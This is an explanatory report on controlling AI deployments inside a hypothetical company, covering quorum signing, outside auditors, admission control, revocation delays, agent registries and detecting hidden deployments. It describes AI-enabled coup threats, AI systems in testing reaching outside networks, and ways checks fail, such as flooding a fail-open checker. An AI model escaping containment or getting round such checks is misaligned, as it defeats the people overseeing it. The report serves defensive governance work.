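Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, moved its validators to new infrastructure and announced plans for 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. Ronin blamed the theft on the small number of validators. That explanation is incomplete, because the number of separate organisations matters more than the number of keys. With 21 validators and a threshold of 11, a single break-in would still have been enough if Sky Mavis had run ten of them and held an old permission to sign for another.

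A register could have revealed the problem if each entry listed who can cause each key to sign, including anyone acting on the owner's behalf. An expiry date on the Axie DAO's permission would have closed this route, since the attack came about three months after the permission was no longer needed.

### How several organisations share control of the internet's root zone

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. It starts from a single file, the *root zone*, which lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .uk. A person who could change that file without anyone else's involvement could disrupt a whole country's websites and email.

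Several organisations divide the work of maintaining the internet's DNS root zone file. ICANN, a non-profit in California, receives requests for changes and checks them through an affiliate. Verisign, an American company, edits, signs and distributes the file. Twelve organisations, including universities, companies and government agencies, run the root servers that answer queries.

Verisign and ICANN also hold separate signing keys. Verisign signs the file with a working key that it regularly replaces. ICANN signs the working keys with a master key that software around the world trusts. Verisign therefore can't introduce a new working key without ICANN, and ICANN depends on Verisign to prepare the file and send it to the servers.

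ICANN uses the master key about four times a year, at ceremonies in secure rooms in Virginia and California. The key stays inside a tamper-resistant device. Before staff can switch the device on, at least three of seven volunteers must unlock the boxes containing its smart cards. The volunteers come from the wider internet community and don't work for ICANN or Verisign. ICANN follows a published script and broadcasts each ceremony.

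When the pandemic stopped most travel in April 2020, volunteers sent their keys to ICANN staff and watched the ceremony by video, so one organisation held all the keys for that ceremony. Larkfield should decide in advance what happens when its outsiders can't attend, so that it doesn't have to invent the rule in an emergency.

Until its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, the United States Department of Commerce also had to authorise each change to the root zone before Verisign made it. The department mainly checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedure. Other governments had long objected to one country having this role. The division of duties between ICANN and Verisign remained after the department's role ended.

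Changes to the root zone are easier to review than AI deployments. A change might replace one server address with another, and a competent person can see at once whether it is correct. Judging whether forty researchers should have access to an unfiltered model takes much longer and leaves more room for disagreement. The volunteers at the ceremonies check that ICANN uses the key as it promised, but they don't judge the changes themselves. An AI company could copy this check fairly easily, but it would still need someone to decide which deployments are acceptable.

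### What Larkfield can do without outsiders

Larkfield can make it much harder for one employee to start or hide a service, even if it shares no keys with anyone else.

Larkfield could keep the key that authorises services inside a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that signs only when enough approvers have presented their own cards. The device would enforce the quorum, so an administrator couldn't lower it by editing a setting. Changing the quorum or replacing a card should take at least as many approvers as starting a service. The weak point is the list of keys that Larkfield's servers trust, because an administrator who could add a second device's key to it wouldn't need the first device. Changes to the list therefore need the same quorum.

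No one person should be able to reset an approver's account. This includes those who maintain the login system, those who can restore it from a backup and the supplier's support staff. Larkfield could test the rule by asking a trusted administrator, with the other approvers' knowledge, to try to obtain a signature without its owner's involvement.

The chief executive can put pressure on all three heads. To limit this, the head of safety could report to a committee of the board, and only that committee could dismiss her or set her pay. This would help most if some of the committee's members had no shares in the company and didn't owe their seats to the chief executive.

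Finally, Larkfield could send a copy of its log to an outside firm every hour. An employee who later deleted an approval would have to explain why the copies differed. The outside firm wouldn't need to be able to read the entries, because a signed root of the log, as described earlier, is enough to reveal a change. It would also be a warning if the copies stopped arriving.

These measures would probably have stopped whoever changed Grok's prompt, if xAI's account is right. They also make theft harder for an intruder, who would need to compromise people in several departments. But Larkfield's leaders choose the approvers, own the device and sign the contract with the firm that receives the logs. If they agreed among themselves, they could lawfully change almost all of these arrangements.

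### When the leaders themselves are the risk

In the formula, leaders who act together are a common cause with c = 100%, so any quorum of their employees is certain to fail, regardless of its size.

This matters more if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Stix and Pistillo, writing for Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argue that companies will have growing reasons to do so. A system that does the work of AI researchers would help the leading company move further ahead, and that lead might be worth more than selling access to the system. Some systems might never be used outside the company. Stix and Pistillo warn that a company could accumulate great power this way without outsiders detecting it, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

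*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who want to seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI systems could do much of this work instead. The paper identifies three particular dangers: systems built to be loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful capabilities. Its concerns extend to heads of state and military officers as well as company executives.

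The same argument applies to separation of duties. When six employees divide a task, all six know about it, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI agents took over the review, the log and the accounts, Larkfield could keep all five duties separate on its organisation chart while the chief executive and one engineer ran everything. Any protection the six people had provided would be lost, even though the approval rule had not changed.

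However, both works describe possible futures, and neither documents a case of an AI company's leaders using an internal system to seize power. Top executives also quarrel, and may not keep a shared secret for long. Frontier companies still employ many people who would notice an unusual use of computing power. These are reasons to think the danger is smaller today than it may become, but none of them is a result of the company's approval rules.

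Stix and Pistillo propose that each company have an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise decisions about internal systems and enforce the company's rules on their use, through technical monitoring and human review. Employees would have different levels of access, depending on their needs and possibly on a security clearance. At Larkfield, such a team would be well placed to notice an engineer's private copy of the model. The board's power to restrain the chief executive would depend on who appoints its members and whether he can replace them.

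Their proposals for sharing information do more to constrain company leaders. Before a company starts using a highly advanced system internally, it would write a system card and tell selected staff and government agencies about the system's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In return, governments might offer access to energy or help with security. The proposals are addressed to companies, which could decline to take part if their leaders wanted to hide a system.

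### Outside sight, outside veto and outside custody of a key

An outsider can restrain Larkfield's leaders in three different ways, and a single outsider might have more than one of these powers.

| Power | What the outsider has | What the leaders can still do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | A right to read the full register and inspect the systems | Start the service anyway | Being free to tell someone who can act |
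| Veto | A right to refuse a deployment | Start it in breach of the agreement | A penalty that costs more than the deployment is worth |
| Key custody | A key without which approved servers won't start a service | Replace the servers or the software that checks the key | Somebody noticing the replacement |

Giving an auditor the right to inspect is the least burdensome safeguard and the most effective against undisclosed deployments. If she can read the whole register, visit the data centres and compare the two, she may find the research service even if Larkfield has left it out of the register. She should also have a duty to report certain facts to a regulator, and Larkfield shouldn't be able to end her contract for doing so.

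A veto gives the outsider a formal part in the decision, but if only a contract enforces the veto, Larkfield could ignore it, as Microsoft reportedly ignored the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The service may have run for a year by the time a court decides whether Larkfield broke the agreement.

When the outsider holds a key, the leaders can't just ignore her veto, because the servers won't start the service without her signature. But they own the servers, so they could install software that doesn't require her key. They could also rent machines elsewhere under another name. Holding the key therefore gives less protection than it seems to unless someone can detect these workarounds. Hardware attestation would reveal the replaced software to anyone who checks the servers, but it wouldn't reveal rented machines that nobody knows to check.

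The outsider should hold only one of the keys. If her signature could start a service by itself, attackers would have a new target and Larkfield would have a new common cause of failure. She also needs to know what she is signing, because a custodian who signs any hash she receives by email gives the appearance of control but adds very little of it.

Giving the key to a government agency would be a natural choice for the most dangerous systems, but it could shift the concentration of power to the government instead of reducing it. A government might approve a service for its own intelligence agency and block one that its critics use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern about heads of state applies here. Requiring a signature from either of two independent organisations wouldn't help, since a government that controlled one wouldn't need the other's signature. Requiring both signatures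 would help, but it would add delay.

For most of Larkfield's deployments, sight with a duty to report is probably enough. The customer interface is already public, and a veto over every fortnightly update would mean a lot of work for little benefit. The case for custody is strongest for internal systems like the research service.

### Delay, secrecy and liability

Companies have reasonable objections to letting outsiders into these decisions.

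The most obvious problem is delay. If a security flaw appears on Saturday night, Larkfield can't wait for an auditor to return on Monday. But the safest response to many emergencies is to stop the service, which wouldn't require the outsider if any one approver could stop it and only starting it took several. For an urgent repair, employees alone could give the short-lived approval suggested earlier, provided the repair doesn't weaken a safeguard or widen access and the outsider is notified at once.

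An outsider with the power to stop a service might use it carelessly or under pressure from a competitor. For a system that hospitals rely on, a stop could lapse after a few hours unless a second party confirms it. For the research service, a stop could last until the usual approvers, including the outsider, agree to restart. Otherwise the leaders could stop the service to satisfy her and switch it on again the next morning without her agreement.

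Secrecy is a more serious objection, because company secrets could also leak through an outsider with deep access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, drawing on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

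They divide access into three broad levels. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers. *Grey-box* access also shows some of the model's internal calculations. *White-box* access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's documents. The risks they list include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists. Persistent access can be expensive, as the permission that Sky Mavis kept after December 2021 shows. Their remedies include giving evaluators only the access they need and setting a time limit on it.

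The study covers independent evaluators and leaves out government regulators. It also concerns people who test models, who need more access than an approver or key custodian does. Larkfield's auditor could check the entry, the hash, the safeguards and the test results without receiving the weights. She could confirm whether the filters are present by sending questions to the service from a computer in Larkfield's building. She would learn that the service exists and roughly what it does, which Larkfield's leaders might most want to keep secret. Better security can't resolve an objection to disclosing that much, because it is an objection to oversight itself.

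The third objection concerns liability. If the auditor approves the research service and it causes harm, the victims may sue her as well as Larkfield. Because of this risk, she might refuse anything unusual, charge a higher fee or insist on a contract under which Larkfield pays her legal costs. Such a contract would make her more dependent on the company she is supposed to check. Larkfield might also argue in court that an independent expert had approved the service.

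A contract or law could keep Larkfield fully responsible for the harm and make the auditor responsible only for failures in her own work, such as signing without reading the test results. She should carry insurance that Larkfield doesn't arrange. Her fee is also a problem, because a company can switch to a more agreeable auditor the next year. A fixed term of several years, or a fund that all AI companies pay into and that appoints the auditors, would make switching harder.

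### The embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed, among other things, that AI companies embed evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

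An evaluator inside the company is much more likely to discover an internal deployment than one who receives a finished model to test. The pledges are therefore mainly promises to let evaluators see what the company runs internally. How much they see will depend on whether they can examine every internal service or only the models the company chooses to show them. At Larkfield, an evaluator with access only to the evaluation environment might never hear of the research service.

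A promise to embed evaluators doesn't by itself give them the right to report to anyone outside the company or the power to block anything. The right to report would require terms that name who may receive the information and protect the evaluators from dismissal. The power to block would require more, such as making the company's servers require the evaluators' signature. Until the companies adopt such terms, outsiders should not count the evaluators as approvers. Both companies also made their commitments voluntarily, so their leaders can change them.

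On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

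An auditor could find that a company has ignored its own controls if the company gives the auditor access to the relevant records. The auditor could send the findings directly to a board committee, which would be better than reporting only to the chief executive. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the auditor could not use it to get a court to stop a company from refusing access or starting a service against the auditor's advice. The auditor could resign and, if the contract allowed, say why.

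## Refusing to run systems that lack authorisation

A register affects a deployment only if something the deployment needs depends on the register. For example, the entry for Larkfield's research service expires on 31 December 2026. Unless other software checks the entry and acts on it, the service will still be running on 1 January and its forty researchers will still be using it. The same would be true if the entry were deleted.

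An AI system needs a machine to run on, weights it can read, credentials for any other service it uses, a route for its users' requests and, in many cases, another company to host or distribute it. Whoever controls any of these can withhold it from a system that lacks authorisation. When software does this automatically, by refusing to start or serve a system without valid authorisation, engineers call it *admission control*.

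### Five places to refuse

| Point of refusal | What the check looks at | Who controls it | What never passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the software | Approvers' signatures on the hash of the files and settings | The team that runs the company's servers | A copy on a laptop or a privately rented machine |
| Releasing the key that decrypts the weights | The machine's attestation and the status of the entry | The keeper of the key | Any unencrypted copy, including every model with public weights |
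| Issuing credentials | Which service is asking, and whether its entry is active | The company's login or certificate service | A system that needs nothing from other services |
| Routing traffic | Whether the address belongs to an active entry | The team that runs the gateway | Users who connect directly, and jobs that take no requests |
| Hosting or distribution by another company | Whether the operator has authorisation for this model and use | The cloud company or download site | Anything on the developer's own machines |

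Kubernetes is a widely used program for running software on groups of machines. According to its *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, its admission controllers intercept requests to create, update or delete something and can reject them. The check happens only when a person or program requests a change, so a service that nobody changes can run for months after its approval lapses. Anyone who can edit the list of checks can also switch them off, and the Kubernetes documentation advises restricting that access.

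Encrypting the weights extends the refusal to machines outside the company's control. Suppose Larkfield stores its model in encrypted form, and a key service releases the key only to a machine whose attestation matches an active entry. An engineer who copies the 400 gigabytes of files to spare servers then cannot decrypt them there. But a machine that has received the key keeps the readable weights in memory, so refusing it the key later has no effect until it restarts. The computers that trained the model also held the weights unencrypted, and someone could have saved a copy.

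Credentials limit what an unapproved system can reach. If the engineer gets a readable copy running, it can answer his questions, but it can't read the company's code or start training runs unless Larkfield's other services accept it. This works only if those services don't trust every machine on the company network. Google Cloud describes an approach in which trust between services depends on each service's identity, where its code came from and what hardware it runs on, without relying on a firewall around the network.

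The quickest way to stop a public service is to stop routing traffic to it. Larkfield's gateway can drop an address within seconds and leave the software running for investigators to examine. The machine running the software must also refuse connections that don't come through the gateway, or anyone who knows its address can still reach the service.

Larkfield controls all of these checks, so its leaders can order exceptions, but they have less power over a check by another company. Of Larkfield's 24 customer endpoints, 16 are on the two cloud companies' platforms, and those companies could demand an active entry before opening each one. But they earn money from every endpoint, so they have little reason to refuse a customer unless the law requires it. A cloud company that only rents out empty machines may not know which model runs on them. A download site can remove a model's weights, but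 people who already have them can keep using them. The research service runs on Larkfield's own machines, so no outside host could refuse it.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes one working system in detail, as it stood in May 2024. Borg is the software that starts and manages programs in Google's data centres. Google uses it to launch more than four billion containers a week, each holding a program and the other software it needs (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025, *How Google Does It*). Binary Authorization for Borg is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or an outsider with an employee's login, from reaching user data without authorisation.

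A program normally goes through these steps:

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer approves it.
2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program. It signs a record of the source code, the build settings and the hashes of the resulting files.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program under a *service identity*, the name by which other services recognise it.
4. Borg's central controller asks Binary Authorization whether the program meets the policy for that identity.
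5. If it does, the controller issues a certificate and starts the program, which uses the certificate to prove its identity to other services.

The default policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in Google's code store, which generally means someone has reviewed it. Any settings supplied at launch must go through the same review as the code. A chatbot's system prompt is such a setting, so a similar rule at xAI could have blocked the unreviewed change to Grok's prompt.

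The check applies even when the person making the request otherwise has permission to run the service. Changing a policy requires a reviewed code change, so an engineer can't quietly relax the rule before launching a program.

This check blocks a program before it starts. Google also checks running programs at least once a day, because someone may have tightened the policy or used the emergency procedure since they started. If a program fails the daily check, Binary Authorization notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the program. A service could break a new rule for up to a day before its owners find out, and for longer if they ignore the message.

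Google offers its cloud customers a related product with the same distinction. According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, the "block and audit log" mode refuses a container that breaks the rules, while "dry run" lets it start and records the breach. Dry runs help a company find faulty rules before those rules disrupt anything. Google began with dry runs, but Lees and Chuvakin write that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically starts enforcing the rules on new projects after only a brief period of monitoring.

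The exceptions matter more for an AI company than they might for a search engine. Services without access to sensitive data can have a weaker policy or none, and a few others can opt out of the launch check if they justify it. Google Cloud also says that human review before launch doesn't suit repeated experiments with machine-learning code, so Google uses "alternative controls", which it doesn't describe. Much of the work on Larkfield's research service would fit that exception. Larkfield could still apply the ordinary launch check to anything that loads its best model by classing the model's weights as sensitive data.

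### One endpoint from approval to withdrawal

On 29 September 2026, an engineer tries to start the research service two days early. The servers refuse to run it because its entry has no signatures. The four approvers sign on 30 September. On 1 October, the servers verify the signatures, the key service checks the attestation and releases the key, the login service issues a one-hour credential, and finally the gateway opens the route.

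Larkfield finishes a new version of the model on 12 October. Its hash differs from the one in the entry, so the servers won't start it. The old version keeps working while the approvers consider a new entry, LKF-0013. They sign it on 14 October with the same expiry date, and the gateway then sends the researchers' requests to the new version. Larkfield keeps the old entry active for a week in case the update fails, then retires it. If Larkfield forgot to retire it, its signatures would stay valid until the end of the year, and an engineer could restart September's version even if the update had fixed a dangerous flaw.

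The entry expires at midnight on 31 December, after several more updates. Everyone has known the date since September, so the login service can make sure no credential outlasts the entry. A credential issued at 11.30pm lasts only half an hour. At midnight the gateway closes the route and the servers shut the program down. The approvers return on 4 January and sign a new entry, and the service starts again.

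On 9 February 2027, the head of security learns that the service has been reading customer data and suspends it at 2pm. Nobody foresaw the suspension, so credentials that the login service has already issued remain valid. Notice of the suspension takes ten minutes to reach the login service, which renews the credential at 2.09pm. The suspended service could keep using that credential until 3.09pm unless something else stops it.

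### How long a withdrawal takes

The longest possible delay is:

delay = time for the news to spread + remaining life of the credential when the news arrives

In the worst case, the issuer renews the credential just before hearing of the withdrawal, so the credential's full life remains. The table below assumes that news of the withdrawal takes ten minutes to spread, that the endpoint answers ten requests a second, and that each credential is replaced only when it expires. In the last column, the software that connects to the endpoint checks the register every five minutes to see whether the entry is still active.

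| | 90-day certificate | One-hour credential | Five-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | 90 days and 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Average delay | 45 days | 40 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Requests answered during the longest delay | 78 million | 42,000 | 9,000 |
| Renewals or checks a year | About 4 | 8,760 | 105,120 |
| Endpoints that stop in a 30-minute outage of the issuer or register, if the rule is to refuse | 0.02% | 50% | All |

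By itself, a 90-day certificate is almost useless for stopping a dangerous service. If Larkfield combined it with a list of withdrawn certificates that customers' software fetched every five minutes, the longest delay in stopping a service would fall to 15 minutes. But if the software accepts the certificate whenever it can't fetch the list, an attacker who blocks the list can keep using a withdrawn certificate until it expires.

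Checking every hour seems a reasonable compromise for most services. Checking every five minutes suits the research service better, because the model could copy a lot of code in an hour. Checking more often than that would gain little while the news takes ten minutes to arrive. Larkfield would do better to have the register notify the gateway directly.

An expired credential also may not stop work that has already begun. A training run that the service started at 1.30pm may continue on other machines after the service loses access. Someone has to trace such jobs and stop them separately.

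### When the register is unreachable

Checks fail too, and then the servers must either refuse everything or allow everything. Engineers call these options *failing closed* and *failing open*.

Kubernetes fails closed by default, so it rejects a request if the program that should check it doesn't respond. Google's hosted version of Kubernetes fails open for Binary Authorization, so if it can't reach the authorisation service, it starts the container and logs the reason. Google Cloud explains that the check runs even when software automatically replaces a failed copy of a program. If the checker were down and all replacements were blocked, traffic would shift to the remaining copies and could overload them until the whole service failed. Gatekeeper, another policy checker for Kubernetes, also fails open by default. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* says that later audits should catch any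 violations it lets through.

When a checker fails open, anyone who can make it fail can bypass it. Google Cloud warns that its product limits how many authorisation requests it handles each minute and allows the launch once a user exceeds that limit. Someone who repeatedly tries to start a forbidden container in quick succession can therefore get it running. The logs would record this, but the container would already be running.

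Larkfield could use different rules for its customer interface and its research service. The interface's servers could keep a signed copy of the last list of approved hashes. During an outage of the register, they would restart anything on that list for up to 24 hours and refuse anything new. This would keep the interface working, but a withdrawal during the outage might not take effect for a day. The research service should therefore fail closed, refusing to start any system while it can't reach the register. If the register went down for half a day, forty researchers would lose some working time, which is a minor loss.

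Renewing credentials earlier would reduce the disruption. If Larkfield replaced its one-hour credentials every half hour, each would have at least 30 minutes left when an outage began, so a 30-minute outage would stop none of the endpoints.

### Emergency overrides and exempted systems

An emergency repair may have to run before anyone has reviewed it, for example when a faulty update takes down a hospital's AI service at night. Google's engineers can use an emergency flag to override the launch check, but they must give a reason. Binary Authorization records the program and a snapshot of its code, then notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The flag also lets engineers start programs when Binary Authorization has broken down. Google Cloud calls the flag a last resort but gives no figures for how often engineers use it.

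Google's customers have a similar override, called *breakglass*. To use it, someone adds a label in the file that specifies what should run. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* says that the product logs every use, even if the container would have passed the check. Customers can set up an automatic alert for these entries. Without one, they may learn of an override only when someone reads the log.

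Larkfield's override should lapse within a day, like its approvals for urgent fixes, and bypass as few checks as possible. An engineer repairing the customer interface may need to run unreviewed code, but doesn't need a key to a different model. If staff use the override every week, Larkfield needs to find out whether the normal procedure is too slow or people are avoiding review.

Exemptions for old systems may be especially damaging because they tend to last. Google's product always admits containers on a customer's exempt list. The customer can exempt one version by its hash, or everything stored in a folder. A folder exemption created for a program in 2024 would also admit any model put there in 2026. Exempting a version label such as "latest" has the same weakness.

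Some exemptions are unavoidable. A checker that has to approve its own replacement could block itself after a breakdown, so Kubernetes advises exempting the area where the checker runs from its rules. Larkfield would have to tightly control who can start software there. Every other exemption should name one hash, an owner and an end date, so that Larkfield has to renew it deliberately.

### What the AWS and Microsoft registers can block

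AWS Agent Registry became generally available on 31 August 2026. AWS (2026) calls it "a private, governed catalog and discovery layer". A team submits a record describing its agent, and a curator approves or rejects the record. InfoQ's *AWS Agent Registry preview* (2026) reported that in the preview version, any edit to a record returned it to draft and required fresh approval, and warned that this would slow down teams whose agents change often.

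That approval governs whether other people can find the agent. AWS's *SDK for PHP V3* lists the operations that software can perform on the registry, such as creating, approving and deleting records, and none of them stops an agent. When an agent is no longer in use, a curator can mark its record as deprecated, which removes it from searches. Caylent, a consultancy that was a launch partner, confirms in *Agent discovery at runtime with AWS Agent Registry* that agents "continue to run in their existing environments". A rejected agent can therefore keep running, and anyone who already has its address and a valid login can use it. A company could have its gateway check the registry before forwarding requests, but the gateway would then block them, not the registry.

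Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) describes the Agent 365 registry as an inventory, but Microsoft (2025) says administrators can also quarantine unsanctioned agents so that users can't discover them. Microsoft's Conditional Access provides stronger controls. A company can use it to refuse credentials to agents that appear compromised, or to allow only agents approved by its human resources department to use that department's data. Microsoft offered these controls as a public preview.

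Microsoft's device-management product, Intune, can block attempts to start an agent. When Microsoft (2026) made Agent 365 generally available in May, customers in its early-access programme could use Intune to find OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer, and block "common ways" of running it on Windows devices. Microsoft planned to add other agents later. Less common ways of running OpenClaw might still work, and this control would not cover a copy of Larkfield's model on spare Linux servers.

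Companies comparing these products should therefore ask what happens to an agent after an administrator rejects it. AWS's registry removes the agent from a catalogue. Microsoft's wider set of products may also revoke its credentials or prevent it from starting, provided it uses Microsoft's identity service or runs on a device the company manages.

### Chip licences that run out

An owner can avoid all the software checks described so far by installing different software, so some researchers propose building a limit into the AI chip itself. *Offline licensing* would let a chip do a fixed amount of work before it needs a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these licences as temporary passwords. When a licence is used up, the chip would shut down or slow until its operator obtained another.

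*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives an example of a licence, signed by a regulator, that lets one particular chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, the licence would last 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. Because it works offline, the regulator couldn't revoke it early. The chip could keep running until it had used its remaining cycles, which would take longer than six days if it sat idle for part of the time.

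The idea remains a research proposal. The 2024 paper gave a best-case timeline in which a firmware update could bring licensing to new and existing chips within 12 months, followed by a more robust hardware version in two to four years. More than a year later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still made the scheme conditional on manufacturers adding the capability to future chips, which would probably require a law or treaty.

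Such a licence would restrain Larkfield's leaders better than a key held in their own building, since a regulator would control renewal. But it would be a crude way to authorise deployments, because the chip counts cycles and doesn't identify the model. A licence that kept the customer interface running could also let an undisclosed research service run. To stop the research service, the regulator might have to withhold licences for chips that customers depend on.

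### Permission to run and limits on what a system does

The research service's entry bars it from customer data and gives it a fixed computing budget. An admission check can confirm that the approvers signed those conditions, but it finishes when the program starts, so other controls have to enforce them afterwards. The customer database must reject the service's credential, and the software that allocates computing power must stop its training runs when the budget is used up. If the database had rejected the credential, the service couldn't have read customer data in February, whether or not its launch had been approved.

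These limits also matter in places that companies may not think of as deployments. Larkfield's evaluation environment has no customers and exists to make the model misbehave, so staff might reasonably see an entry as unnecessary paperwork. Google allows development and testing programs to run with fewer controls if they can't reach sensitive data. That makes sense for ordinary software, which rarely breaks out of its test machine, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI systems in testing or training had reached networks outside the companies.

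The entry for an evaluation environment should therefore name the person who can shut it down and list every network address it may contact. For most tests, that list could be empty. Larkfield should use equipment outside the test machine to block all other connections, because a model that gains control of the machine could switch off a firewall running on it. If a test needs software from the internet, staff can copy the files to an internal server beforehand. An attempt to reach an address not on the list should suspend the test and alert the person named in the entry, at any hour.

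## Finding deployments that are not on the register

A Larkfield engineer who runs a free model on a machine rented with his own credit card does not go through any of the company's checks, so someone has to look for his system. The usual method is *reconciliation*, which means comparing the register with records that the register's author does not control and explaining every difference.

### Comparing the register with other records

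A reviewer at Larkfield might match each item on the month's cloud bill to a register entry, much as accountants reconcile a company's books with its bank statements. Any item left unmatched may be an unregistered deployment, while a register entry that doesn't appear on the bill may be for a service that somebody switched off months ago. The reviewer should get each record directly from whoever keeps it, because an engineer who hides a service could also leave it out of a summary.

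| Record | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | Work on the company's own machines that no entry explains | Rented machines, laptops, anything smaller than the metering error |
| Bills | Rented machines, AI subscriptions, unexpected electricity use | Free services, personal credit cards, spare machines the company already owns |
| Network traffic | Connections to AI companies, requests to unlisted addresses | Models that run entirely on one computer, devices outside the company network |
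| Issued credentials | Programs with permission to use company data or an outside AI service | Systems that borrow somebody's login or need none |
| Certificates | Internet names that someone has set up for a secure service | Services without a certificate, or with one that covers all the company's names |
| Purchases | Chips that the company owns but has not declared | New services on old chips, rented chips |

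Different records reveal different unregistered deployments. The engineer who starts a private copy of the model on Larkfield's spare servers adds nothing to the cloud bill and buys no chips, but his copy uses computing time. The product team that opens a trial version before anyone has approved it may use little computing time, but it probably needs a certificate for a new web address. Public certificate issuers normally record their certificates in transparency logs, so even an outsider could find that address.

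### A balance of computing hours

Suppose Larkfield's cluster delivers 1,000,000 accelerator-hours in a 720-hour month. An accelerator-hour is one hour of running time on one accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. Registered work accounts for 965,000 of the month's accelerator-hours.

unexplained hours = 1,000,000 − 965,000 = 35,000

equivalent accelerators = 35,000 / 720 ≈ 49

The gap equals about 49 accelerators running day and night. It could also be 98 accelerators running for half the month, or thousands of small jobs that nobody recorded.

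If the meters may be wrong by 2%, the total could be off by 20,000 hours, or about 28 accelerators. The balance therefore can't reliably reveal a smaller deployment. Metering error alone can't explain a gap of 49 accelerators, but the true gap could be anywhere from 21 to 76.

Three copies of Larkfield's 400-gigabyte model could run all month within the error of 28 accelerators, since eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold one copy with room to spare. Larkfield could improve the balance by metering smaller groups. In a group of 100 accelerators, a 2% error is two accelerators, which is too few to run one copy. Repeating the balance every month would also help if the errors were random, but not if a meter always read 2% low.

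The 965,000 hours are harder to check than the total. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain, an AI chip may achieve anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software. One of their methods estimates the hours from the number of calculations the operator declares:

hours needed = declared calculations / (chip's maximum calculations per hour × share of the maximum achieved)

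Suppose Larkfield declares a training run of 10²⁴ calculations, on accelerators that can each do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The run needs about 694,000 accelerator-hours at 40% of the maximum speed and 556,000 at 50%. If Larkfield reaches 50% but claims 40%, it can hide 139,000 accelerator-hours, which is equivalent to 193 accelerators running all month and seven times the metering error. An inspector who assumed 50% would prevent this, but would also wrongly accuse an honest company that managed only 40%. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a company become more efficient, and checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

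Repeated calculations cause a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often redo calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ calculations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a third of the work would look unexplained even though the company had hidden nothing.

### Traces on office computers

A computing balance doesn't cover staff laptops, where many unapproved agents run. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes what the usual records miss. Network logs show a connection to an AI service but not which program opened it, and the connection may go through a reseller with an unfamiliar name. Software inventories list installed products, so they can miss a home-made agent, which may be a few dozen lines of code with no installer.

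Security teams often look for suspicious behaviour instead. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do many ordinary programming tools. Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins" of their test agents, which ran the same program but connected it to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin.

The researchers' own detector for Windows also checks which service a program is connected to, mainly by reading the computer's cache of recently used domain names. It flagged none of the twins and found each of the 12 test agents in most runs. These tests used one workstation and agents the researchers had written themselves, so the results don't show how many false alarms a large office would get.

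Timing is a more certain weakness, because some names stay on the list for only one to five minutes and the detector normally runs once an hour. It detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan out of three. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, all eight scans in a working day would miss the agent only 4% of the time. But every scan could miss an agent that ran for two minutes at the same time each hour. The detector also missed agents in WSL 2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

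### Estimating what nobody has seen

Comparing the results of two separate searches can help estimate how many endpoints both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake.

Suppose a search of Larkfield's network traffic finds 80 unregistered endpoints, a search of its bills finds 60, and 48 appear in both. The traffic search found 48 of the 60 endpoints in the bills, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the endpoints, then:

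estimated total = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The searches found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different endpoints between them, which leaves an estimated eight that nobody has seen.

This assumes that endpoints in the bills are no easier to find in the traffic than other endpoints, which is false when some systems are hidden. If another 30 endpoints ran on personal machines outside the company network and their owners paid for them privately, neither search could find them. The results would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 130.

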